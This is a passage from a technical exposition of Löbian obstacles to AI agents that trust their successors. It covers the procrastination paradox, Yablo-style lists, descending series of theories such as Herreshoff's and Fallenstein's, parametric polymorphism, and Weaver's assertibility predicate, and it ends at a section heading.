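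No other proof in a consistent theory would let the agent wait. Suppose that at every step the agent waits exactly if T proves "I will press the button at some later step". (This is an idealisation, since no program can finish searching through all proofs.) If T were inconsistent, it would prove this sentence at every step, and the agent would always wait. So if the agent ever presses the button, T is consistent, and T can prove this conditional. If T also proved that the agent will press later, it would prove its own consistency. A consistent T can't do that, so the agent presses the button at the first step.

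### The procrastination theorem

Suppose each version of the agent has its own theory, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and each Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Because the indices increase, the sequence never runs out, unlike the one that began with T₇. This seems to avoid the obstacle, since no theory is directly required to prove its own soundness.

Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if each theory in such a series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models and are therefore unsound. Yudkowsky gives their theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a technical note from a workshop in December 2013.

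The button example provides a proof. Let P(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button", and let agent n wait exactly if Tₙ proves P(n). Then P(n) is equivalent to

for some m > n, Tₘ does not prove P(m).

P occurs on both sides, but a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable supplies a P for which PA proves this equivalence. Now reason in Tₙ:

1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or waits.
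2. If it presses, then some agent after agent n presses, so P(n) holds.
3. If it waits, then Tₙ₊₁ proves P(n + 1). Since Tₙ₊₁ is sound, P(n + 1) is true, and some agent after agent n + 1 presses. That agent also comes after agent n, so P(n) holds.

So Tₙ proves P(n) for every n. Every agent then has the proof it needs to wait, and no agent ever presses. Each P(n) is therefore false of the ordinary numbers, although Tₙ proves it, so the ordinary numbers can't be a model of any Tₙ.

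The proof requires that arithmetic be able to define the series, a condition that the statement of the theorem leaves out. The condition is needed because "Tₘ does not prove P(m)" has to be a formula of arithmetic in which m is a variable. The proof doesn't cover series too complicated for arithmetic to define, but these would be no use to an agent that has to compute its successor's theory, since arithmetic can define any series that a program can generate. A related theorem in *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) needs no such condition. It applies to theories that also cover sets of numbers, and to a certain class of statements about all such sets. It shows that there is no infinite series of these theories, definable or not, in which every theory is sound for that class of statements and proves that the next theory is too.

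Agents procrastinate even if they trust each other's theories only to be 2-consistent, which is much less trust than the full soundness schema expresses. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false sentences of the form "there is a number such that every number passes a certain test". This much trust is enough because line 3 uses the soundness of Tₙ₊₁ only for P(n + 1), which has that form ("there is a number m such that no number codes a certain proof"). Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, cite a theorem to the same effect by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh, that no program can list an infinite series of 2-consistent theories each of which proves the next one 2-consistent. Such series do exist for 1-consistency.

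### An agent that will press, though none of them does

If a program can list the theories, Tₙ also proves, for each particular later agent, that the agent will wait. For example, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves P(n + 1), and so that agent n + 1 will wait. Yet Tₙ proves that some later agent will press, so it is ω-inconsistent. The truth theory FS is also ω-inconsistent, because of McGee's sentence. In a nonstandard model of Tₙ, the agent that presses has one of the extra, infinite numbers and comes after all the ordinary agents.

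These theories can still be consistent. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a consistent series with full trust, though Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that it is unsound. The logician Albert Visser had a similar construction, which Łełyk and Walsh present as follows. If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (set theory without the axiom of choice), Tₙ consists of a weak theory of arithmetic and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Otherwise, Tₙ is only the weak theory.

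We assume that ZF is consistent, so the exception never applies, but the consistency proof depends on the exception. We can argue within ZF that if ZF is inconsistent, the trust stops at some number, which makes T₀ a finite tower of soundness schemas built on a weak theory. ZF proves that such towers are consistent, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove this, since the proof of the contradiction can be checked, and ZF would then prove its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out, so T₀ is consistent. The other theories are therefore consistent too, because if T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove both that it is and that it isn't.

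Another argument from the second incompleteness theorem shows that every theory in this series proves, falsely, that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that reasons in T₀ therefore expects the line of trust to end at some agent that has only the weak theory, can't justify waiting and presses the button, but it can't say which agent that is.

### Yablo's endless list

In 1985 the philosopher Stephen Yablo published a relative of the liar paradox in which no sentence appears to refer to itself. It is an infinite list of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, in which each Sₙ reads

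"For every m > n, Sₘ is not true."

Suppose some Sₙ is true. Then all the later sentences are untrue, including Sₙ₊₁. But all the sentences after Sₙ₊₁ are also untrue, which is what Sₙ₊₁ states, so Sₙ₊₁ is true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence in the list is true. But then every sentence after S₁ is untrue, which makes S₁ true.

This list has nearly the same structure as the button, though neither Fallenstein and Soares nor the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* connects the two. If each agent in an endless line has perfect foresight and presses the button if and only if no later agent will, then "Agent n presses" behaves exactly like Sₙ, and there is no consistent account of what the agents do. If we replace foresight with proof, the contradiction disappears, just as it did when Gödel's sentence replaced the liar. What the agents do then depends on which theories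 they use.

| Each agent presses unless ... | Result |
|---|---|
| a later agent will in fact press | a contradiction, as in Yablo's list |
| T proves that a later agent will press, where all the agents use the same consistent T | every agent presses |
| its own theory proves that a later agent will press, where each theory proves the next one sound | no agent presses |

The closest published comparison involves gods instead of programs. *A Yabloesque variant of the Bernardete Paradox* (Oxford University Press, 2015) links Yablo's list to José Bernardete's 1960s puzzle about a walker and an infinite series of gods, each of whom intends to stop her under a certain condition.

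An even better match for the agents is a list that Beall (1999), in *Completing Sorensen's Menu*, modelled on Curry's paradox. Each sentence λₙ in it reads

"If all the later sentences are true, then 1 = 0."

To prove λ₁, suppose that all the later sentences are true. Then λ₂ and all the sentences after it are true, so 1 = 0. This proves λ₁. We can prove every other sentence in the list in the same way, so all of them are true. In particular, all the sentences after λ₁ are true, so λ₁ implies that 1 = 0.

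Suppose we replace "λₘ is true" with "Tₘ proves λₘ". Since 1 = 0 is false, λₙ then amounts to P(n), the claim that some later theory does not prove its own sentence in the list. Beall's proof of λₙ becomes the proof that Tₙ proves P(n), which uses the soundness schema to get from "Tₙ₊₁ proves it" to "it is true". Only his last step, deriving 1 = 0, has no counterpart, because Tₙ would have to prove that *all* the later theories prove their sentences. Tₙ can prove this for each of them separately but not for all of them at once, so it stays consistent.

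Yablo's own paradox depends on the same step. The encyclopedia reports Jeffrey Ketland's 2005 result that the individual sentences in Yablo's list don't produce a contradiction in first-order arithmetic, even together with a general principle about their truth. They are only ω-inconsistent, and are all true in a nonstandard model. The contradiction requires a single general statement that covers the whole list.

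Graham Priest objected in 1997 that the list is circular after all. Writing it in arithmetic requires a self-referential predicate, one that amounts to "no number greater than x satisfies this predicate". The same is true of P, which also came from the diagonal lemma. The encyclopedia accepts Priest's point but questions whether it explains the paradox, because every predicate of arithmetic is circular in this way and most of them are harmless. It also describes a version by Roy Cook that uses infinitely long sentences and avoids this kind of circularity. The dispute matters little for the agents, since each agent is concerned only with those after it and the line of agents still goes wrong.

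### Does the argument just lack a base case?

A mathematician's first thought may be that the procrastinating agents are attempting an induction with no base case. Each agent relies on the next agent's conclusion, but none reaches the conclusion on its own. The remedy would be to make the order of agents well-founded, so that every line of successors ends. The last agent has nobody to leave the button to, so it presses it.

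This diagnosis is correct, and Yablo drew a similar lesson about truth, concluding that Tarski's solution needs a language at the bottom as well as a separation of languages. Kripke observed in 1975 that separation alone permits a chain of languages that goes down forever, each with a truth predicate for the one below, and he wondered whether paradoxes could arise there. Visser showed that they can, and he remarks in *Enayat Theories* (2019) that his argument becomes Yablo's paradox if we ignore the indices that mark the levels.

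Requiring well-foundedness as a remedy, though, brings back the limit that the endless line was supposed to remove. The hierarchy from T₇ down to T₀ is well-founded, so an agent that starts at T₇ can put off pressing the button at most seven times, but it can also approve only seven rewrites.

A designer could try to limit only the postponements. The agent could rewrite itself forever, but it would have to do each task before a countdown reached zero. The agent would then press the button, but the theories would still be unsound. P(n) is equivalent to a statement about numbers and proofs, and Tₙ proves it whether or not anyone builds agents that follow the rule about the button. The countdown protects one task from one false theorem, and we would have to know in advance which other decisions might rest on similar false theorems.

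### Is an infinite problem a fair test?

Many ways of making decisions fail when there is no last step, including some that involve no proofs or self-trust. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a game in which an agent can quit with its winnings or flip a coin for a chance to multiply them. If the multiplier is greater than two, flipping always has the higher expected value. An agent that maximises expected value therefore keeps flipping until it loses, which is bound to happen after finitely many flips. One could conclude that the button problem shows only that infinite problems are strange, and that a real agent will never face one.

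But the coin game is difficult for a reason that doesn't apply to the button. Whenever the agent considers quitting, one more flip really is better in expectation, so there is no best time to quit. With the button, the agent can get everything it wants by pressing at the first step, and it fails only because it has proved something false. It seems fair to expect a reasoner to succeed when the first available move is already the best possible.

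The agent can fail even if the world doesn't last forever. If it knows that step 1,000 is the last, it will press the button by then, since at that step it has no later self to rely on. But if its model of the world has no last step and the power fails after step 1,000, it will have waited a thousand times without pressing. The problem comes from the agent's assumption that there is always a later step, and a designer who doesn't know how long a system will run may well leave out a final date.

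### Would it help to reward the agent for acting early?

The button example depends on a tie, because pressing later is worth exactly as much as pressing now. If the agent could wait only after proving that waiting is strictly better, it would press. But this stricter rule causes a problem for the Gödel machine that Fallenstein and Soares consider, which has to prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. Since the machine can't rule out that its present theory is inconsistent, it can't rule out that its present verifier will, by luck, accept the best action. So it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

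Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, is a more natural change. Suppose pressing at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ, so pressing now, at step 0, is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 0.9. Because the agent trusts its successor, it can conclude that waiting is worth at least 0.9, but it needs a value of at least 1 to justify waiting. Its theory also proves that no later press is worth more than 0.9, so if the theory is consistent, the agent can't justify waiting and presses. It presses even if its theory is one of the unsound Tₙ.

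Fallenstein and Soares also discuss a version of their agent with discounted rewards. If someone falsely claims that one plan earns this agent at least as much in total as another, the error shows up after finitely many steps, when the first plan has fallen so far behind that all the remaining rewards together could not make up the difference. The claim therefore has the form "at every step, a certain calculation gives the right result", and for claims of this form there are sound theories that can trust one another indefinitely. "I will press the button eventually" does not have this form, because however long the agent has waited, it might still press later.

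The drawback of discounting is that it changes the goal, since the agent in the example did not care when it pressed the button. Some goals are also hard to discount. Suppose the goal is to preserve something for as long as possible, and each further step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The first 50 steps then contain more than 99% of the total value, so the agent would find preserving the thing for 50 steps almost as good as preserving it forever. A milder discount only delays the point after which further preservation adds almost no value.

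## Can each agent in an endless line trust the next?

A line of agents that starts at T₇ ends after seven rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an endless line in which every agent can use the parent's argument to approve the next. Three of the ideas in their 2013 paper fail, and how they fail helps explain the constructions that work.

### Three attempts that fail

The first idea is an action criterion that endorses itself. The parent has to get from "T proves that act b passes" to "b passes", so we can try to build this step into the criterion. The diagonal lemma gives us, for every act b, a sentence C(b) with

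T ⊢ C(b) ↔ ((b → G) ∨ □C(b)).

This kind of sentence, with one copy for every act, would have let Weaver's machine build any ship. For every b, T proves □C(b) → C(b), as the parent needed, so by Löb's theorem T also proves C(b).

The second idea is to give every agent a theory of its own. Agent n reasons in Tₙ, which consists of PA and all sentences of the form

if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a result by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one series of theories fits this seemingly circular definition, in which T₀ refers to T₁, T₁ refers to T₂, and so on without end. The axioms of T₀ mention only a formula that picks out the axioms of T₁, and the diagonal lemma can supply a single formula, "x is an axiom of Tₙ", that works for every n.

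The series is well defined but inconsistent. If we take 0 = 1 for φ, each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and PA can prove that this holds for every n. Let F be the sentence "every theory in the series is inconsistent". Now reason in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves F. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves F.
2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Tₙ proves that F is false.
3. Every Tₙ is therefore inconsistent, which is what F states.

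So PA proves "if PA proves F, then F", and by Löb's theorem it proves F. Each Tₙ then proves both F and its negation.

Line 2 requires PA to prove the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", not just each case separately. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that no program can list an infinite series of consistent theories extending PA if PA proves this general statement about them. Any repair must therefore keep PA from proving the statement.

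Truth predicates do not help here. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* reverses Tarski's hierarchy, so that each level's truth predicate applies to sentences containing the predicates of higher-numbered levels, with no last level. With such a predicate, we can prove that the next theory's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. The construction therefore implies the plain series, so it is also inconsistent.

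The third idea is to accept any number of nested "provably"s. A limit of seven boxes allowed only seven successors, so we might let every agent accept □ⁿG, which is G with n boxes, for any n. The trouble is that the parent knows the successor will have found a proof for *some* number of boxes, but not which number. It can prove only

for some n, □ⁿG,

and this is not the same as proving □ⁿG for a particular n. Weaver's machine was in the same position with A ∨ □A.

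We could add the new sentence, P, to the list of licences. But when a successor accepts P, its parent can conclude only □P, and by Löb's theorem T proves □P → P only if it already proves P. We would then have to add □P, □□P, and so on, which restarts the count from a higher level, as happened with T_ω.

### Trust with a condition attached

Herreshoff repaired the second attempt by making each agent's trust conditional. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". Tₙ now consists of PA and all sentences of the form

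if ψ(n), and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and Tₙ can confirm ψ(n) for its own n by a finite calculation. Tₙ then has the full soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so each agent n can approve agent n + 1 by the parent's argument. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent. Line 2 of the argument above therefore fails, and the series doesn't collapse.

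This is nearly the same as Visser's construction from the discussion of the button, and the same argument shows that all the theories in this one are consistent if ZF is. According to Łełyk and Walsh, Visser's original series also extended PA, so he had essentially this result 25 years before Herreshoff.

The drawback is that every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof begins by adding the axiom Con(ZF) to each Tₙ to form a theory Uₙ.

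1. Con(ZF) implies ψ(n), so Uₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. PA can prove this for every n at once, since Uₙ no longer has to check ψ(n) by calculation.
2. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that ZF is inconsistent, then by soundness ZF would be inconsistent, contrary to the new axiom. So Uₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove this. In other words, Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.
3. PA can therefore prove "for every n, Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent". By the argument against the plain series, every Uₙ is inconsistent.
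4. Adding Con(ZF) to Tₙ produces a contradiction only if Tₙ refutes Con(ZF). So every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

Changing the condition would not help. The same argument shows that, for any checkable ψ that holds of every number, each Tₙ proves that ψ fails somewhere. By the procrastination theorem, every series of this kind with full trust is unsound.

The false theorem could affect what an agent does. Suppose a dangerous pump will run until a computer finds a contradiction in ZF, and the agent's goal is only that the pump eventually stops. The agent can prove that the pump will stop, so it may leave the pump running and do something else.

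In *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, Visser (1988) contrasts such series with the more familiar ascending ones, in which each new theory adds trust in a theory we have already accepted. He writes that descending series "rest on presumption". In T₀ we claim to know that T₁ is sound, in T₁ we claim the same about T₂, and we never reach a theory that we accept on other grounds.

### An unspecified number of steps

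Fallenstein's first repair keeps one theory for all the agents. Its name, parametric polymorphism, comes from programming, where it means code that works for data of any type. We add to the language of arithmetic a new constant κ, which stands for some natural number, without saying which. The theory T consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

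The axioms refer to T itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. They express a slightly weakened trust. When an agent learns that T proves a statement about κ, it may conclude that the same statement holds for κ − 1, if κ is not 0.

T is sound whichever number κ stands for. We can prove this by induction.

1. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so all the new axioms are trivially true. PA's axioms are true as well, and so is everything that T proves.
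2. Suppose that everything T proves is true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. The new axiom for φ states that if T proves φ(κ), then φ(n). If T does prove φ(κ), then φ(κ) is true when κ is n, by our supposition. But this means that φ(n) is true, so the axiom is true.
3. So everything T proves is true for κ = 0, then for κ = 1, and so on for every number.

T still obeys Löb's theorem. If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then T is consistent". T can't prove κ > 0, since it would then prove its own consistency. Like the 7 in T₇, κ is the number of levels of trust left, but no agent knows its value.

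Now consider a line of agents that all use T and the same action criterion. At time t, an agent may perform an act only if T proves that the act is safe for κ steps, meaning that if the agent performs it, nothing goes wrong in the κ steps that begin at t. Suppose the parent wants to build a successor that will take over at time t + 1. It reasons in T:

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps in which anything could go wrong, so building the successor is safe for κ steps.
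2. If κ > 0, consider what the successor does at t + 1. If it performs an act, then T proves that this act is safe for κ steps from t + 1.
3. By the new axiom, the act is in fact safe for κ − 1 steps from t + 1. If the successor performs no act, nothing of importance happens, which is also safe.
4. Nothing goes wrong at time t itself, which the parent can check directly. One step and κ − 1 further steps make κ steps, so building the successor is safe for κ steps.

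This is the criterion the parent had to meet. The parent loses a step by relying on the successor's proof but regains it by having started one step earlier. The successor can then approve its own successor by the same argument, so the line can go on forever without any agent moving to a weaker theory.

From outside, we can draw a stronger conclusion than the agents can. T is sound for every value of κ, so an act that T proves safe for κ steps is safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever. T itself cannot generalise from κ to every number. If it could, it would turn "if κ > 0, then T is consistent" into "if any number is greater than 0, then T is consistent", and so prove its own consistency. Although the line is safe forever, no agent in it can prove this by the same argument.

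Counting down κ works only when time advances a step with each act of trust. If an assistant tells the agent that T proves an act is safe for κ steps if performed now, the agent can conclude at most that the act is safe for κ − 1 steps, one fewer than it needs. It must then check the assistant's proof line by line, as Weaver's machine had to, unless its designers also let it act on proofs that a proof exists.

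The construction doesn't help with goals that don't count steps. Every model of PA becomes a model of T if we let κ be 0, so T proves no sentence without κ that PA does not already prove. Suppose the goal is that someone presses the button at some time. If an agent waits because its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will, it can prove only "if κ > 0, someone will press". It can't rule out that κ is 0, so it lacks the trust in its successor that would justify waiting, and it has to press the button itself.

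### Trusting only what a calculation could refute

The third repair goes back to a series of theories but asks for less trust. Fallenstein, in joint work with Paul Christiano, lets Tₙ consist of PA and the single axiom

if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent,

where ψ(n) now means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. As before, Tₙ can check ψ(n) and so prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, while PA can't prove this for all n at once.

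Consistency is much weaker than soundness, but it is enough to guarantee the truth of theorems of the form "at every time, a certain checkable condition holds". Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved a false claim of this form. Then the condition would fail at some particular time, and a finite calculation would confirm the failure. Since Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, it would also prove that the condition fails then, so it would be inconsistent. This argument uses only elementary arithmetic, so Tₙ can prove that every theorem of Tₙ₊₁ of this form is true.

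Even a consistent theory such as PA* can prove a false claim that something will eventually happen, because there may be no calculation that refutes it.

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". If a program could simulate the world, then a finite calculation can determine whether the world survives until time t, so the goal has the right form. If a calculation can also determine whether the successor performs act b, then "if b, then G" has the right form too, and the parent can trust the successor's proof of it. The line of agents can then continue indefinitely.

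All these theories are sound if they are consistent, because each one's only new axiom states that the next is consistent. The consistency proof is like that for Herreshoff's series, but simpler. If n coded the first contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ would prove the same theorems as PA, Tₙ₋₁ the same as PA with the axiom Con(PA), and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves all of these theories consistent. Fallenstein notes that the construction doesn't need set theory. We can replace "a contradiction in ZFC" with "a contradiction in T₀", and then have to assume only that the theories we get from PA by repeatedly adding consistency statements are consistent.

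Each successor is slightly weaker than the theory before it, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not prove this itself. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which reflects how far the theory can carry arguments by induction. These ordinals never rise along the series, and they can't fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the ordinal of PA from the start.

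Logicians found a series of this kind decades earlier. Łełyk and Walsh report that Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an infinite series of theories, each proving the next one consistent. They add that Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found such a series in which all the theories are sound.

### Why this series escapes the procrastination theorem

The procrastination theorem does not apply to Fallenstein's series because it assumes that each theory proves the full soundness schema for the next. The theorem's proof uses this assumption to infer that the successor's theorem "some later agent presses the button" is true. Fallenstein's theories do not allow this inference for claims that something will happen. The agent therefore can't justify waiting by relying on its successor, so it presses the button.

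This seems to leave out most of what we would want an agent to do, since a goal usually requires something to happen. A deadline solves part of the problem, because a calculation can determine whether someone has pressed the button before step 1,000. For an agent with no deadline, Fallenstein and Soares use discounted rewards.

Let step t have the weight wₜ, and let the weights of all the steps have a finite sum. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the value of a plan is the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by the weight of its step. The agent may choose action a over its fallback action f if it can prove that a is worth at least as much. This is a comparison of two infinite sums, but the following statement is equivalent to it:

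for all numbers m and n, what a earns up to step m, plus all the weights after step m, is at least what f earns up to step n.

The left side is the most that a could be worth given its first rewards, because no later reward can exceed 1. The right side is what f has already earned. If a is worth at least as much as f, the left side is never below the right. Conversely, as m and n grow, the weights after step m shrink towards 0 and the two sides approach the true values of a and f, so if the inequality holds at every stage, it also holds for those values.

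For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The fallback action f earns a reward of 1 only at the first step, so it is worth 0.5. Action a earns a reward of 1 at the second step, the fourth, the sixth and so on, so it is worth 1/3. Suppose a theory proved that a is at least as good as f. After the first step, a has earned nothing, but the remaining weights add up to 0.5, so it could still reach 0.5. After the second, it has 0.25 and could still earn another 0.25. After the third, it still has 0.25 but can earn at most another 0.125, so a calculation covering three steps refutes the claim.

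This works only if the rewards, the weights and the sum of all the weights are fractions that a program can calculate. The agent subtracts the earlier weights from that sum to get the total of the infinitely many remaining weights. Under these conditions, Tₙ can prove that if Tₙ₊₁ proves the comparison, the comparison is true. Fallenstein and Soares's agent can then approve an unlimited number of rewrites.

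The criterion has to be "at least as good". "Strictly better" has the opposite form, because it says that at *some* stage a calculation will show one plan to be permanently ahead. A parent that demanded strict improvement could infer from its successor's proof only that the new plan is no worse.

### How much more trust is possible?

Each of Fallenstein's theories proves that the next is consistent, while each of Herreshoff's proves that the next is sound. Between these two properties are 1-consistency and the stronger 2-consistency. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) shows that no program could list a series in which each theory proves the next 2-consistent, but that a program could list such a series for 1-consistency. When a 1-consistent theory proves that some calculation will end, it is right. It is also right when it proves a claim of the form "for every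 x, there is a y that passes a certain test", such as "every request will eventually get an answer".

With this much trust, an agent can sometimes justify waiting. If it has limited time to search for proofs at each step, and a program could simulate its world, then "someone will press the button" is a claim that a certain calculation will end. A 1-consistent theory proves this claim only if it is true, so if an agent waits because of that proof, someone will eventually press the button. But the proof may not put any limit on how long that takes.

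Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov independently asked whether 2-consistency becomes possible in a more complicated series, which a program could list only if it could look up whether any given program ever halts. Łełyk and Walsh found that such a series exists if it gives the axioms of each theory one by one. If it instead gives each theory as a program that generates the axioms, no such series exists in which each theory can prove that there is a next one. An agent that builds a successor presumably has to supply a program, so even the ability to look up which programs halt would not seem to help it.

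All these series consist of odd theories. Pakhomov and Walsh point out that the theories mathematicians use in practice seem to be well-ordered by strength, with no endless descending series among them, and that all the known exceptions are artificial. Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's theories are typical of these exceptions. The condition about contradictions in set theory is unrelated to the agents' work and serves only to stop PA from proving too much about the series.

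| Construction | Is it sound? | What can a parent trust? | What is the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's conditional series | No, every theory proves that ZF is inconsistent | Everything the successor's theory proves | The agents can rely on false claims that something will eventually happen |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for every value of κ | What the successor proves about κ, but only for κ − 1 and if κ > 0 | Goals have to count steps, and the agents can't generalise from κ to every number |
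| Fallenstein's series | Yes | Claims that a checkable condition holds at every time | The agents can't rely on a successor's proof that something will happen unless it has a deadline |

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also took their constructions to satisfy a demand for reflectively coherent belief, which is that if an agent knows it can prove every instance of a general statement, it should be able to prove the statement itself. Weaver showed that no consistent theory of the relevant kind meets this demand for its own proofs, so the constructions meet it only between one theory and the next. In Herreshoff's series, Tₙ can infer "for every k, A(k)" from "for every k, Tₙ₊₁ proves A(k)", but not from "for every k, Tₙ proves A(k)".

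This is still enough for Weaver's spaceship, which is safe if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. An agent that uses Tₙ in Herreshoff's series can prove that PA proves each case. Since Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, the agent can infer that every sequence ends, and build the ship. With parametric polymorphism, the agent can infer only that this holds if κ > 0, and it can't prove that κ > 0. In Fallenstein's series, the agent can't infer that every sequence ends at all, because that is a claim that something will happen, so it has to leave the ship unbuilt.

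## Can a system vouch for itself in a weaker sense?

A consistent theory can't prove its own soundness schema, "if φ is provable, then φ." It might still prove something weaker about all its own theorems. Weaver responds to the paradoxes about his machine M with a theory that proves that all its theorems are *assertible*.

### A weaker word than "true"

A sentence is assertible, in Weaver's sense, if it has a perfect rational justification, which he calls a warrant. In mathematics, a warrant is a proof, meaning a completely convincing argument and not a list of formulas in some fixed theory. We will write Wφ for "φ is assertible". W is a new basic symbol, like "true" in the axiomatic theories of truth, and it can apply to sentences that themselves contain W. Its axioms are:

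- "φ and ψ" is assertible if and only if both parts are.
- "φ or ψ" is assertible if and only if at least one part is.
- "Every number has property P" is assertible if and only if every instance is.
- "Some number has property P" is assertible if some instance is.
- If φ and "if φ, then ψ" are assertible, so is ψ.
- Capture: φ → Wφ, for every φ.

Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, in which "if φ, then ψ" means roughly that we could turn any proof of φ into a proof of ψ. Capture then requires only that we can recognise a proof when we have one, because a proof of φ that we recognise also shows that φ has a proof. In classical logic, capture seems far too strong, since a sentence might be true without anyone being able to prove it.

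Weaver leaves out the converse, release, which is Wφ → φ. He considers release circular because accepting it means accepting all proofs as valid, including those that use release. Someone who has proved Wφ should still be entitled to infer φ, and some of his earlier systems have a rule that allows this. He omits the rule here because it would complicate his main theorem.

Intuitionistic logic also lacks the law of excluded middle. Weaver restores it for sentences of ordinary arithmetic but not for sentences that contain W. Two supposed proofs might each be valid only if the other is, and then there may be nothing to settle whether either proof's conclusion is assertible.

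### The assertibility liar

The diagonal lemma gives us a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". The theory can refute it:

1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible.
2. By capture, L is assertible. This contradicts line 1, so not L.
3. By capture again, "not L" is assertible.

Refuting a sentence does not show that it has no warrant, so we cannot infer from "not L" that L is not assertible. If L used "true" in place of "assertible", we could infer from "not L" that L is not true, which is L itself. Here we can conclude only that if L were assertible, then L and "not L" would both be assertible, and so would 0 = 1.

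Release would restore the paradox. It implies that if L is assertible, then L. Since we have refuted L, it follows that L is not assertible. But this conclusion is L itself, so we would have both proved and refuted L.

Excluded middle is nearly as damaging. It implies that L either is or is not assertible. We have already refuted "L is not assertible", so L is assertible, and therefore so is 0 = 1. Every other sentence is then assertible too, which isn't strictly a contradiction but makes the predicate useless.

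Suppose that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Then L is not assertible either. But that statement is L itself, which the theory has refuted, so the theory also refutes the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible. An agent that uses W can therefore never reassure itself that contradictions have no warrant. A classical reasoner would go on to conclude that 0 = 1 *is* assertible. The theory avoids this conclusion only because it lacks the law of excluded middle.

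### Every theorem is assertible

Let S be a theory that extends PA. Weaver builds a larger theory, S_W, by adding W, its axioms, and induction for sentences that contain W. He then adds a "jump" axiom, which states that all the axioms listed so far are assertible. Capture provides this for each axiom separately, but there are infinitely many axioms, and the theory needs one statement that covers them all.

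S_W can now prove that for every φ, if S_W proves φ, then φ is assertible. We reason within S_W by induction on the lines of an arbitrary proof of φ. If a line is one of the listed axioms, it is assertible by the jump axiom. If it is the jump axiom itself, it is assertible by capture. If it follows from earlier lines by modus ponens, it is assertible because those lines are. So every line is assertible, including the last, which is φ.

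This is much like the proof that everything PA proves is true, but that proof takes place in a stronger theory than PA. Weaver's argument takes place in the same theory whose proofs it covers, but in exchange that theory must do without the step from Wφ to φ. Capture and the axiom about "if" give W the counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, so Löb's theorem applies to assertibility too. If S_W proves Wφ → φ, it already proves φ.

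S_W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Like any theory of this kind, it proves that for every n, the statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for "every", so is the statement that no n codes such a proof. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule this out, because S_W cannot infer that it is consistent from the fact that its consistency is assertible.

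Weaver shows from outside the system that if S is sound, then S_W never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or such a sentence with any number of W's in front of it. Assuming only that S is consistent would not be enough, because if S is PA*, which proves that PA proves 0 = 1, then S_W proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver gives M such a theory and one new rule: if a sentence A licenses an action, then WA licenses it too. This settles the case in which M has proved only A ∨ □A, where □ now means "provable in S_W":

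1. A ∨ □A.
2. A ∨ WA, since whatever is provable is assertible.
3. WA ∨ WA, by capture, and hence WA.

It also settles the case of the ship that is safe if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. M knows that for every n, PA proves that the sequence starting from n reaches 0. S_W contains PA, so each of these statements is assertible. The general statement is then assertible by the axiom for "every", so M may build the ship.

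The rule does not let us delete "provable" from every true sentence. Deleting it from the true sentence □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1) produced the falsehood Con(PA) → 0 = 1. Weaver's axioms block this step because they let us infer W from □ but not □ from W, and they don't let us combine the two sides of an "if" under a single W.

M concludes that "the ship is safe" is assertible, but never that the ship is safe. Its designers have told it that assertibility is enough. They can justify this instruction with Weaver's theorem about sound theories, but M can't use the theorem because it can't prove that S is sound.

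### Delegating action

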